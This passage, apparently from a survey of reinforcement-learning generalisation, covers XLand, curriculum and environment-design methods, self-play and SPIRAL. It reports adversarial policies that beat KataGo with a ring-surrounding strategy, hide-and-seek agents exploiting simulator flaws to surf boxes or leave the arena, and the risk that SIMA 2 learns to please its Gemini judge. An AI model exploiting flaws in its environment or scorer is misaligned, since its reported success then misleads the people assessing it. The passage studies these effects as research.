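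Many familiar games can be expressed in this language. In hide-and-seek, the seeker's goal is "I see the opponent" and the hider's is "the opponent does not see me". Stooke and colleagues calculate that about 200 basic conditions allow more than 10^37 different two-player games when each goal has three options with three conditions each. A world of nine by nine tiles has more than 10^16 possible layouts.

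These numbers describe combinations of a small set of parts. Every player has the same controls for moving, looking, grabbing and using a gadget, and receives images and goals in the same format. Objects obey the same physics and gadgets work the same way in every world, and goals use only the four relations. XLand can therefore test transfer to new layouts, goals and opponents, but not to different controls or to goals that its language cannot express.

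The network also has knowledge of that language built in. One part of it estimates how much reward the agent would earn by pursuing each option of its goal on its own, and steers the agent towards an option that looks better than its current plan. This works because a perfect player can expect at least as much reward from a goal whose options are joined by "or" as from the best of those options alone. Some of the agent's flexibility with new goals therefore comes from its designers' knowledge, which is the problem Chollet warned about.

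### How the agents trained

A randomly chosen XLand task is likely to be too hard or too easy for a given agent. In training, the current agent and a policy that acts at random therefore each play a proposed task ten times before the agent trains on it. The program keeps the task only if it passes three checks:

- The agent rarely gets a high score.
- The agent reliably does better than the random policy.
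- The random policy does badly.

One possible threshold would exclude any task on which the agent scored more than 450 in any of its ten attempts. Suitable thresholds change as agents improve, so several agents train side by side with different ones. When one agent outperforms another on all the measures, a copy of the stronger agent with slightly altered thresholds replaces the weaker one. Over time, the chosen tasks involved stronger opponents, more direct competition and fewer alternative ways to earn reward, although nobody had programmed that sequence.

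Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents in this way. After the first, each generation spent its first 4 billion steps partly imitating the best agent of the previous one, and that agent also joined the pool of opponents. To encourage exploration, the first two generations earned rewards for alternately satisfying their goal and undoing it. The ordinary reward gives agents a reason not to move things, because they may lose a reward that they are already receiving but cannot see. Later generations went back to the ordinary reward, because repeatedly undoing a goal does not train agents well to keep it satisfied.

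The researchers removed these parts to test their importance. Early in training, after 16 billion steps, an agent with the full method earned some reward in 84 per cent of tasks, while one without task selection or the exploration reward learned nothing useful. In a later stage, removing only task selection lowered the score on the agent's weaker tasks by about 65 per cent. Removing the population of competing agents lowered it by about 20 per cent, and replacing the goal-reading network as well lowered it by about another 30 per cent. A fifth-generation agent also overtook a fourth-generation agent that had kept training for the same time. The agent therefore needed tasks it could learn from at each stage, not just an enormous number of possible tasks.

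### What the agents could do in new games

The main test combined 1,678 pairs of a world and a game with seven sets of co-players, giving 11,746 tasks. The program kept every test game and every test world out of training, including versions of a game that differed only in the colours of the objects. Games offer very different amounts of reward, so Stooke and colleagues divided each score by the best score that a set of trained agents could achieve. A score of 100 per cent is therefore not the maximum possible.

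| Best agent from | Tasks with any reward | Score at the 10th percentile | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

The 10th percentile is the score that the agent exceeded on nine-tenths of the games, so most of the progress after generation 2 came on games where the agent had been weak. Stooke and colleagues examined the 5 per cent of tasks on which the agent earned no reward and concluded that people could not solve them either. Most required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a certain floor. The paper's claim that the agent earns reward in every task a person could solve depends on this check. The claim concerns breadth more than skill, since a single rewarded step out of 900 counts as earning reward.

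The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training. One was capture the flag, in which a player must bring the opponent's cube to its own base while its own cube is also there. The final agent had trained on about 700,000 games, none of them capture the flag. It usually fetched the cube and found its way back to base, whereas the fourth-generation agent often failed to find its way or lost the cube when the opponent tagged it.

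Hide-and-seek provided a more systematic test. OpenAI had earlier trained agents on hide-and-seek through self-play, but this agent had not trained on the game. Stooke and colleagues saved 13 versions of the fifth-generation agent at intervals of 10 billion steps and played every version against every other in 1,000 worlds. The later versions were better at both hiding and seeking, although the versions had never trained against one another. Since the earlier versions serve as a baseline, the improvement must have come from practice on other games. Some of those games required the agent to see another player who was pursuing an unrelated goal, so hide-and-seek combined familiar parts in a new way.

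The agent also coped with some situations that could not have arisen in training. In 500 simple tasks, the researchers changed its goal partway through, and it did almost as well as an agent that started afresh with the new goal. In a world without ramps, where the target stood on a higher floor, it threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab with its gadget and climbed up. Stooke and colleagues describe this as tool use but admit that the agent may just throw things when it has no better plan. One successful attempt shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it works.

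The agent never earned any reward on six of the 42 hand-written tasks. Three of the six required it to move another player to a particular place. In two of these, the other player was programmed to follow the agent, so the agent only had to walk to the right floor. It could not see the other player's goal and did not experiment to find out how that player would respond. Most of the tasks that Stooke and colleagues had set aside as impossible also required moving another player. The near-perfect coverage in the main test therefore excludes a kind of task that the agent was bad at even when it was possible.

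The agent also failed when it had to bridge a wide chasm to reach an object. It walked into the chasm and could not get out. No training world had contained a place without an exit, so the agent had never needed to avoid one. The chasm violated the condition in Chen and colleagues' theorem that the agent can recover from any mistake.

Some failures disappeared with a little practice. Stooke and colleagues trained the XLand agent for a further 100 million steps on each of several hand-written tasks, which took about half an hour and was less than a thousandth of the final generation's training. The agent averaged 39 per cent of the 900-point ceiling before this practice and 77 per cent after it, while a new agent given only the 100 million steps averaged 9 per cent. With practice, the XLand agent also learned to lead its follower to the right floor. The new agent earned nothing in most tasks,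 because an untrained agent rarely stumbles on a reward and so has little to learn from. The XLand agent could already find its way around and handle objects, so it soon found rewards.

### Finding out the rules during the test

The physics of XLand never changed, so its agents did not have to learn how a new world worked. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes a second version, XLand 2.0, in which each task can include its own rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube may turn into a purple cube when they come close together. Some or all of these rules may be hidden from the player. No policy can reliably solve a task with hidden rules on the first attempt, because the player has to find out which combinations work.

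The team's agent, AdA, therefore plays each task several times in a row. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The objects then return to their starting positions, but AdA keeps its memory. In training, AdA had one to six trials per task. Discovering a rule in the first trial can lead to reward in later ones, so reinforcement learning favours policies that experiment early and use what they find. At test time the network's parameters stay fixed, and everything AdA learns about the task is in its memory. AdA's scores on later trials come after several complete attempts at the same task, so they measure adaptation rather than zero-shot transfer.

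In one hand-written task, combining the wrong pair of objects made them disappear, so the player could no longer succeed. AdA tried different combinations in its first trials, and some led to this dead end. Once it found the right pair, it collected those objects directly and became faster with each trial. With eight trials, its final score was close to that of a version of AdA given extra training on the test tasks. More trials improved AdA's score on over 80 per cent of 1,000 generated tasks not included in its training. It kept improving with up to 13 trials, more than twice as many as it ever had in training. Its score on a single trial was no worse than that of an agent trained only on single trials.

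The team also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as people did, especially over the first few trials. Absolute scores are less reliable for this comparison because the human players reported a lag in the controls that may have held them back. The team therefore also measured AdA and the players against their own best scores, and the pattern of improvement was similar. People could use one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand's generated tasks. AdA solved a task with demanding controls that the human players failed.

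"Human-timescale" in the title refers only to the time AdA needs on a new task. Its training lasted 100 billion steps, which would take more than a century at the game's normal speed. People came to the test with a lifetime of experience with physical objects, but little experience in XLand. The result shows that long practice on tasks with hidden rules can produce quick learning on new tasks of that type. It does not show that AdA generally learns as efficiently as a person, and the tool task suggests that AdA does worse where training offered few examples.

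A simple recurrent network, whose memory compresses everything it has seen into one running summary, failed to adapt in these tasks, while networks that could look back at individual past moments succeeded. Longer memories and larger networks improved the scores further, especially when the agent had many trials.

Variety still mattered with far more tasks than in CoinRun. Agents trained on 25 billion tasks (50,000 worlds paired with 500,000 games) scored higher than agents of the same size trained on 200 million (4,000 worlds paired with 50,000 games), and the difference was larger for the bigger network. The number of distinct worlds and games is probably a better measure of variety than the number of pairings, since many pairings share a world or a game. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* also reports that larger networks gained less from training on simpler worlds,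 so the difficulty of the tasks, as well as their number, can limit progress. The team ran these comparisons with one random starting point each, reporting that repeated runs had differed little.

### Varied machines and commercial games

In XLand every player has the same body. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) removed that restriction in *Kinetix*, a two-dimensional physics world whose levels consist of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. A level may contain a walking machine, a car or a gripping arm, so the same network output can have quite different effects in different levels. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping the green shape away from red ones. The researchers trained one agent on tens of millions of generated levels, then tested it on human-designed levels. It solved some of them without further training. After additional practice on a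 particular level, it did much better than an agent that started from scratch, and it solved some levels that agents trained from scratch never solved. As in XLand, broad practice made the agent competent enough to find its first rewards. Kinetix provides much less evidence about transfer to new goals, because its goal never changes.

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, described in a technical report in December 2025, works in commercial video games that were not designed for training agents and that differ in their rules, appearance and objects. The agent sees the screen, receives instructions in ordinary language and acts through a keyboard and mouse. Its developers kept some games out of training, including the Viking survival game ASKA, and found that SIMA 2 carried out more instructions in them than its predecessor, SIMA 1. A held-out game of this kind is further from the training than a new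 XLand game because another company invented its contents, although the agent still sees and acts in the same way.

SIMA 2 also starts with a large advantage over XLand's agents because it builds on Gemini, Google's language model. Gemini could already interpret a request to light a campfire, and its training text may well have included discussions of survival games. Measuring what practice in other games contributed would therefore require comparing SIMA 2 with the same Gemini model before its game training, given the same controls.

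The developers also let SIMA 2 practise without human demonstrations. A Gemini model proposed tasks and scored the agent's attempts, and the agent then trained on that experience. In one experiment, the agent practised in urban worlds made by Genie 3, a model that generates explorable worlds from descriptions, and the developers tested it in natural ones. An improvement in the natural worlds cannot come from memorising particular streets. It could still come from better use of the controls or from learning which behaviour gets high scores from Gemini. Distinguishing these from a better understanding of the tasks would require a separate judge, ideally a person.

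## Do automatically chosen training tasks help?

Much of the XLand agents' progress came from a program that chose tasks of suitable difficulty. Other researchers have studied this kind of selection by itself, mostly in small mazes, where training takes so little compute that they can compare many methods. In unsupervised environment design, as they call it, an algorithm chooses or generates levels to suit the learner.

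Random levels waste training because reinforcement learning needs some attempts to go better than others. When every attempt succeeds because a level is too easy, or fails because it is too hard or unsolvable, the algorithm gets little or no evidence about which moves were good. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) paired random instructions with random levels and found that only 2.7 per cent of the pairs could be completed. An instruction might be to open a red door in a level with no doors.

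Random levels may not train the skill that matters, even when they are solvable. A program that scatters blocks over a grid rarely lines them up into walls, so the agent practises avoiding obstacles but not searching a maze.

### PAIRED: levels that a second agent can solve

PAIRED, the regret-based method of Dennis and colleagues, trains three networks together: an adversary that builds levels, a protagonist (the agent the developers want to train) and an antagonist (a second agent that plays the same levels). Each round has four steps:

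1. The adversary builds a maze one object at a time. It places the agent's starting point, then the goal, then one block per step.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The adversary and the antagonist earn more when the estimated regret is high, and the protagonist earns more when it is low.

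Some invented returns show which levels this favours. A quicker solution earns more, as it does in these mazes.

| Level | Antagonist's best | Protagonist's average | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short maze | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Long maze | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goal behind a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary gets no reward for the open room or for walling off the goal. It gets the most for the short maze, the easiest level that the protagonist usually fails and the antagonist can solve. Once the protagonist masters short mazes, the regret on them falls and the adversary must build longer ones, a progression that nobody has to program.

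Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with training on random levels and with training against a purely hostile adversary, which earned more the worse the agent did. They trained five agents with each method and gave each agent ten attempts at every test level. Agents from all three methods did well on simple levels with an unusual number of blocks, although the hostile adversary's agents were clearly worse on a grid with 50 blocks. Results differed more on harder levels designed by a person. In a labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40 per cent of attempts, against 10 per cent for the hostile adversary's agents and none for agents trained on random levels. In another maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 per cent of attempts and the others never did.

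PAIRED therefore helped, but its agents still failed most attempts at both mazes. The test mazes were unusual arrangements of the same blocks and goals used in the training levels.

A second experiment tested agents on changes that the adversary could not make. During training, the agent controlled a simulated one-legged hopper while the adversary pushed on its joints. The researchers then changed the hopper's mass and friction. PAIRED agents coped better than those trained against a hostile adversary, which eventually became strong enough to make hopping impossible. This shows that PAIRED avoids a bad curriculum, but without a comparison to random pushes, it does not show that PAIRED is better than no curriculum.

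### Replaying good levels and editing them

Training a network to build levels is difficult, and later methods mostly avoid it. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) generates levels at random, lets the agent try them, and stores those with the highest estimated regret. It alternates between trying new levels and replaying stored ones, favouring stored levels that have high estimated regret or that the agent has not played recently. In a common variant, robust PLR, the agent learns only from the replayed levels.

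ACCEL adds an editing step to PLR. It takes a level that the agent has recently replayed, randomly moves or adds a few objects, and stores the result if its estimated regret is high. Levels can therefore become more complex over many rounds of edits, whereas PLR relies on the random generator to produce a complex level in one go.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, compared these methods on eight hand-made mazes, with eight training runs per method. Agents trained on random levels solved the mazes in 76 per cent of attempts, PLR agents in 83 per cent and ACCEL agents in 86 per cent, when both curricula used a common regret estimate. The standard errors were 2 to 5 points, so PLR's lead over random levels could easily be chance. As in the PAIRED tests, the mazes used only parts that the random generator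 also used.

POET, a system from 2019, evolves tasks and solvers together. It keeps populations of terrains and simulated two-legged walkers, produces many new terrains, tests every walker on each, and discards terrains whose scores fall outside limits set by hand. Walkers also move between terrains, so a skill learned on one can help on another. This produces a collection of specialists instead of one general agent. Dennis and colleagues point out that the work on POET did not investigate whether its walkers did better on new terrain. In their own approximation of POET, which drew adversaries and agents from two populations, the agents learned to solve mazes about as long as those solved by agents trained on random levels.

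### Which levels can an agent learn from?

PLR and ACCEL normally replace exact regret with one of two estimates. Both use the part of the agent's network that predicts future reward. Maximum Monte Carlo takes the best return the agent has achieved on the level and subtracts the predicted return. Positive value loss measures how far the agent's results exceeded the predictions, ignoring moments when they fell short.

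Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether these estimates identify useful levels. They used JaxNav, a simulated world in which a wheeled robot drives to a goal guided by laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the robot never solved to those it always solved, and compared each level's score with its learnability:

learnability = p × (1 − p)

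Here p is the fraction of attempts in which the agent solves the level. If only reaching the goal earns reward, p is the chance that an attempt provides a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. A level the agent solves half the time has a learnability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while a level it solves 5% or 95% of the time has a learnability of only 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

Maximum Monte Carlo didn't correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the robot had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is inaccurate predictions, since a robot that sees little of its surroundings can't predict its return well.

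Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability, generates 5,000 random levels by default, has the agent try them all, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent then trains on an equal mix of these and new random levels, and the program rebuilds the collection every 50 rounds.

None of the established regret methods outperformed ordinary random training when four robots shared a JaxNav level. With one robot, all methods had similar average success on new random levels. Most methods also did about equally well on a standard set of hand-made mazes.

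Differences between the methods appeared in a harsher test. Rutherford and colleagues tested each agent on 10,000 solvable levels, then retested it on the ones where it did worst, so that bad luck in the first round would not count against it. Sampling for Learnability did best on these levels in JaxNav and in the mazes. A curriculum can therefore improve performance on rare, difficult levels even when it leaves the average unchanged. However, these test levels came from the same generator as the training levels.

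The researchers also tried a curriculum that chose the levels the robot failed most often from a set containing only solvable levels, which is close to using exact regret. It performed as well as Sampling for Learnability. The same rule did badly when the generator could also produce unsolvable levels, because the robot always fails those and the rule therefore favors them. Regret methods seem to do poorly because they estimate regret badly, not because regret is a bad way to choose levels.

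### How exact regret can stall training

A different problem with exact regret is that practice cannot always reduce it. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that the agent cannot tell apart. The goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other, and the agent earns 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly. The best it can do is guess at random, for an expected return of 0. A policy designed for either maze alone would earn 1, so the guessing agent has a regret of 1 in both.

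If the other levels are ordinary mazes with a maximum reward of 0.9, even an agent that fails all of them has a regret of at most 0.9 on each. An adversary that maximizes regret will therefore keep choosing the T-mazes, and the agent will stop improving on the mazes it could learn to solve. The agent already satisfies the regret rule, which limits only the worst regret.

Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, works in stages. The agent first trains on the levels with the highest regret. The algorithm then sets those levels aside and holds the agent's behaviour fixed in every situation that could arise in them. It repeats the process on the levels that the agent can tell apart from those. At equilibrium, each stage leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and cannot raise the worst regret on the remaining ones. The practical version uses a few stages and only approximately preserves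 the earlier behaviour.

In one test, an agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. On some levels it could see which lever was correct, and on others it had to guess, for ten times the reward or penalty. Using exact regret, PLR trained its agent almost entirely on the guessing levels. That agent failed even when it could see the correct lever, while ReMiDi's agent chose correctly every time it could see it. ReMiDi's agents also solved more held-out mazes after training on a mix of ordinary mazes and T-mazes.

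Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to produce stalling, and they acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. This is partly, they say, because the usual estimates of regret are imprecise, so better estimates could make stalling more common. Choosing levels by learnability would not prevent stalling either. An agent guessing in the T-mazes succeeds half the time, so these levels would keep the highest possible learnability, 0.25, however long it trained.

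### Building a level as the agent explores it

By 2026 researchers had returned to networks that build levels, because random generation becomes less useful as levels grow. Mead and colleagues added a key and a locked door to their mazes. In most random levels the agent can reach the goal without the key, so it rarely has to learn to use it.

A network that builds a whole maze in advance receives a single score for dozens of placements, many in places the agent never visits, so it is hard to learn which placements mattered. Mead and colleagues' method, DEGen, starts with a blank maze and fills in squares only when they come into the agent's view. Each group of placements is then scored on the part of the attempt that followed it.

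DEGen also uses a new estimate of regret, maximised negative advantage, based on drops in the agent's predicted return. Suppose the agent's network predicts a return of 0.8 at a junction and 0.2 after the agent turns left. Better play from the junction might have earned about 0.6 more, so the turn adds to the estimated regret. The predictions may be too optimistic, so any level the agent has never solved scores zero.

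The choice of estimate made a large difference even without DEGen. On hand-made mazes that required the key, agents trained on random levels succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts. PLR agents succeeded in 29 per cent with Maximum Monte Carlo and 3 per cent with positive value loss, so choosing levels with either estimate was worse than choosing them at random. With the new estimate, PLR agents succeeded in 84 per cent.

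The next table compares success on the same test mazes after training on grids of different sizes. All three methods use the new estimate.

| Training grid | PLR | ACCEL | DEGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 | 84% | 90% | 93% |
| 17 × 17 | 77% | 57% | 78% |
| 21 × 21 | 43% | 31% | 80% |

The two larger grids had half as many training updates as the smallest, so size alone may not explain the drop from the first row. The second and third rows had the same amount of training, and only DEGen maintained its performance between them. However, the researchers gave each method the same number of updates, not the same running time, and DEGen took roughly four times as long to run as PLR or ACCEL. The test levels again combined the same parts as the training levels: walls, a key, a door and a goal.

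### Levels written by a language model

Most of these methods vary only a level's layout. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) have a language model write levels as short programs, which can also change what the agent starts with, how combat works and what counts as success. They use Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and descends through increasingly dangerous floors.

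The system picks a stored level that the agent solves at least half the time but whose existing variants the agent mostly fails. It gives the language model a description of that level and the agent's success rates, and the model proposes a new level and writes the code for it. The system then runs each program briefly and discards those that crash. In one case, a level supplied the materials and workstations for making iron armour. Once the agent did well there, the model wrote a version with a larger goal and without those supplies. A fifth of training always takes place in the ordinary game.

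After 2 billion training steps, Mitsides and colleagues tested the agents on 1,024 new worlds of ordinary Craftax. Their own agents averaged a return of 48.55 and defeated a gnome warrior in 15 per cent of attempts, which no competing agent did. The best competing agents, trained without any curriculum, averaged 41.59, more than those trained with PLR or Sampling for Learnability. Those two methods could choose only among terrain layouts, which do not determine the skills a player needs.

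Removing parts of the system reduced the gain. When the language model could choose only goals, and not starting conditions or rules, the average return fell to 42.82. When it wrote levels without information about the agent's performance, the return was 41.12, about the same as with no curriculum. Varied levels therefore helped only when they suited what the agent could currently do.

The researchers score levels by learnability and acknowledge that an agent could keep training indefinitely on a level whose outcome depends on chance. They suggest also measuring how fast the success rate is changing, which would be zero on such a level.

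The training levels could have unusual rules, but the test worlds came from the ordinary game's generator, which was also used for part of the training. So the experiment shows that invented levels can help an agent learn a difficult game, but it doesn't show whether they prepare the agent for a different game.

### Choosing the instruction as well as the level

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues applied PLR and ACCEL to pairs of a level and an instruction, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Their method, ATLAS, keeps pairs with high estimated regret, and its ACCEL version can edit the instruction, the rooms or both. The researchers tested the agents on 150 hand-made problems. Some required planning that the instruction did not mention, such as leaving a door locked because opening it would make the task impossible. The problems used the same kinds of objects and commands as the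 training, but in new combinations.

When the program drew instructions and levels separately, only 2.7 per cent of pairs were solvable, and agents trained on random pairs solved almost nothing. PLR and ACCEL agents did far better because both methods gradually filled their stores with solvable pairs. One version of ACCEL started with a single room, one object and a one-step instruction, and reached a similar final score through edits alone.

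The researchers then changed the generator so that instructions mentioned only objects present in the level, which made 83.4 per cent of pairs solvable. Random training now matched the curricula, at about 91.6 per cent on the hand-made problems. PLR and ACCEL gained only 1 to 3 per cent from the change. So in this environment, curricula helped mainly by filtering out impossible tasks, and a modest improvement to the generator helped almost as much.

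### Faster learning or wider transfer?

A curriculum might help an agent reach the same ability sooner, or let it handle tasks it would otherwise never manage. These are hard to tell apart in experiments that stop after a fixed amount of training. In Dennis and colleagues' experiments, agents trained on random levels never solved the labyrinth, but in Mead and colleagues' experiments, such agents solved a maze of the same name in 51 per cent of attempts after about 3.9 billion steps. The two studies used different software and settings, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that agents trained on random levels can eventually learn to solve some of these mazes.

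The clearest evidence for faster learning comes from ATLAS, where ACCEL improved faster than PLR early in training and ended with about the same performance. Speed matters most when the amount of practice is limited. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) describes a teacher network that learns to use an agent's scores on a fixed set of test levels to choose that agent's training levels. The paper reports better results than earlier methods when the teacher can use only a limited number of levels per agent. The teacher must first practise on many agents, so the benefit depends on having more agents to train afterwards.

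Some experiments suggest that choosing tasks automatically can do more than speed up learning. Mead and colleagues also trained agents on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to marked squares and one badly placed box can make a level unsolvable. Most random levels were impossible. Agents trained on random levels solved none of 20 puzzles from an existing collection, while agents trained with ACCEL succeeded in about half of their attempts. Agents trained with Sampling for Learnability succeeded in only about 2 per cent, although that method had done well in mazes. The test puzzles were as large as 13 by 13 squares, compared with 9 by 9 in training, so the test went somewhat beyond the training range. Nothing in the results indicates that random training was progressing towards success, though it might have succeeded with vastly more practice.

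The data thus support the view that automatically chosen tasks speed up learning and help agents solve more of the tasks that the generator can produce but rarely does. They provide little evidence about tasks outside the generator's design. The test that altered the hopper's mass and friction is an exception, but it included no comparison with random training. In the other tests, the agents kept the same controls and observations, and their new goals used familiar terms.

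CoinRun shows that choosing levels automatically cannot make up for variation that developers left out of the generator. While the coin is always at the right-hand end, ranking levels by regret or learnability cannot favour an agent that looks for coins over one that runs right. If the generator occasionally moves the coin, an agent that runs right has high regret on those levels, and a curriculum that estimates regret accurately would select them far more often than chance. This could give a rare variation much more influence on training.

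## What self-play prepares an agent for

In a two-player game, the opponent sets the difficulty, so training doesn't need a list of levels. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent, so its skill rises with the agent's. As long as the copies remain evenly matched, each wins about half of its games. Curriculum methods search through thousands of mazes to find this mix of success and failure.

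The agent also practises only the situations that its copies create, and the copies tend to share the same habits. If two copies of a delivery robot compete for a lift and both always race for the door, neither will learn to deal with a rival that stands inside and blocks the way. Researchers have tested self-play agents against unfamiliar opponents in the same game, on other tasks in the same world and, with language models, on mathematics problems unrelated to the game.

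### Beating the last version without improving

Rock-paper-scissors shows how an agent can keep winning without getting better. Suppose version 1 of an agent always plays rock, and each later version trains only against the one before it. Version 2 learns to play paper, version 3 learns scissors, and version 4 learns rock again. Each new version beats its predecessor in every game, but version 4 is identical to version 1. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, all four average zero against a player who chooses at random.

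Keeping old copies as opponents can break the cycle. If each new version trains against all earlier ones, the mix of moves across those versions approaches one-third each of rock, paper and scissors. This mix is a Nash equilibrium, and no opponent, however unfamiliar, can beat it on average. Every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has an equilibrium with a similar guarantee. This is the best theoretical reason to expect self-play to prepare an agent for unfamiliar opponents.

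The guarantee is only against losing. Against a player who chooses rock 60 per cent of the time and each other move 20 per cent, always playing paper averages 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points per game, while the equilibrium mixture averages zero. The guarantee also doesn't extend to other games, and it holds only if training has reached the equilibrium. In a game as large as Go, an agent can be far stronger than any person without having reached it.

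### A superhuman Go program meets a stranger

KataGo, a freely available Go program, learned mainly by playing itself and is stronger than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022, revised 2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker learned by playing repeatedly against KataGo, whose network stayed fixed. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

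Amateurs can beat the attacker at ordinary Go. Its main strategy is to let KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surround the ring. KataGo defends the ring too late and loses all of it. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. It also worked against other strong Go programs that the attacker had never played, so the weakness is not unique to one network.

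Self-play may not correct a network that wrongly rates the ring as safe, because both players are copies of that network. The network also gives a low value to moves that attack the ring, so neither copy attacks it. Neither copy then loses a game because of the mistake, so training gets no signal to correct it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added hand-made positions with such rings to its training. For the second, the researchers trained attackers and defenders in alternating rounds, and for the third, they built a Go program with a different type of network. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers won about 90 per cent of games against the first and about 80 per cent against each of the other two. Most of the reliable new attacks still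 used rings.

Those win rates describe programs from 2024. To show that it was more robust, a later program would have to withstand an attacker trained against the finished program. Withstanding the published attacks would not be enough, since some of the defended programs had done that too.

### Hide-and-seek and the skills it taught

Go attackers still play the game they trained on, but OpenAI's hide-and-seek study, *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), tested whether competition also teaches skills that are useful for other tasks. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers trained in a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each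 game. After that, each hider earned 1 point per step if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite.

The reward never mentioned boxes or ramps, but six strategies appeared in turn:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them to form a shelter.
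3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to jump into the shelter.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders began moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before they built.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.
6. Hiders locked all the boxes they were not using before they built.

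Each strategy created the problem that the next one solved. The researchers had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps away. Agents could ride boxes only because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. Some hiders also found a way to leave the play area behind a screen of boxes. Competition led agents to discover flaws in the simulator as well as useful skills, and a skill that depends on such a flaw is useless in a world without it.

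The sequence of strategies also depended on random variation between games. When Baker and colleagues reduced this variation, fewer strategies appeared, and some hiders simply carried boxes around as shields. Self-play supplied the opponents, but a program still had to vary the rooms and objects.

Reward could not show whether the agents were improving, because the average score may stay the same whether both teams improve equally or both stop learning. The hiders' reward continued to fall even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues therefore gave the trained agents five tests with the same controls, observations and types of object as in training. They compared the trained agents with new agents and with agents ("explorers" in the table) that had been rewarded for reaching situations they had rarely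 visited.

| Test | What the agent had to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear to the left or right behind a wall and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than explorers |
| Lock and return | Find and lock a box among six rooms, then return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes could be locked | Slightly better than both |
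| Construction from a blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as new agents, but slightly slower learning |

In all five tests the researchers trained some part of the network further, so these are not zero-shot results. In the counting test they trained only a small addition that read the answer from the agent's memory. In the others they reset the network's last layer and continued reinforcement learning. They used only three training runs per method (six for the blueprint test), so small differences between methods are uncertain.

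The most surprising result is that building shelters over hundreds of millions of games did not help the agents learn to build one around a cylinder. Baker and colleagues suggest that the network's skills were entangled, so further training could not easily separate building from the rest of hide-and-seek. They conjecture that the gains on three tests came from reusing the network's representation of objects and surroundings, and that better results on the other two would have required reusing whole skills.

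"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" reports that agents saved later in hide-and-seek training did better on navigation tests, which it attributes to better memory. Performance on construction tests did not track progress in the game. XLand tested transfer in the opposite direction and had a more encouraging result, as practice on many other games improved its agents' hide-and-seek. Breadth of tasks may therefore matter more for transfer than the number of strategies one contest produces.

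### Language models that play against themselves

A language model can play a text game and then attempt a mathematics problem, because it reads and writes text in both. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used this to test transfer from games to mathematics, which are much less alike than hide-and-seek and building. The models played noughts and crosses, a simplified poker game called Kuhn Poker, and a negotiation game in which players trade resources. One model played both sides, with its role given in the instructions. On each turn it wrote out its reasoning and then a move. The game's program scored a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and reinforcement learning made the model more likely to produce the text that had led to wins.

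The two roles are often unequal, since the first player in noughts and crosses has an advantage. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average *b* of the results for each role in each game, and trained on

advantage = result − *b*

If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 per cent.

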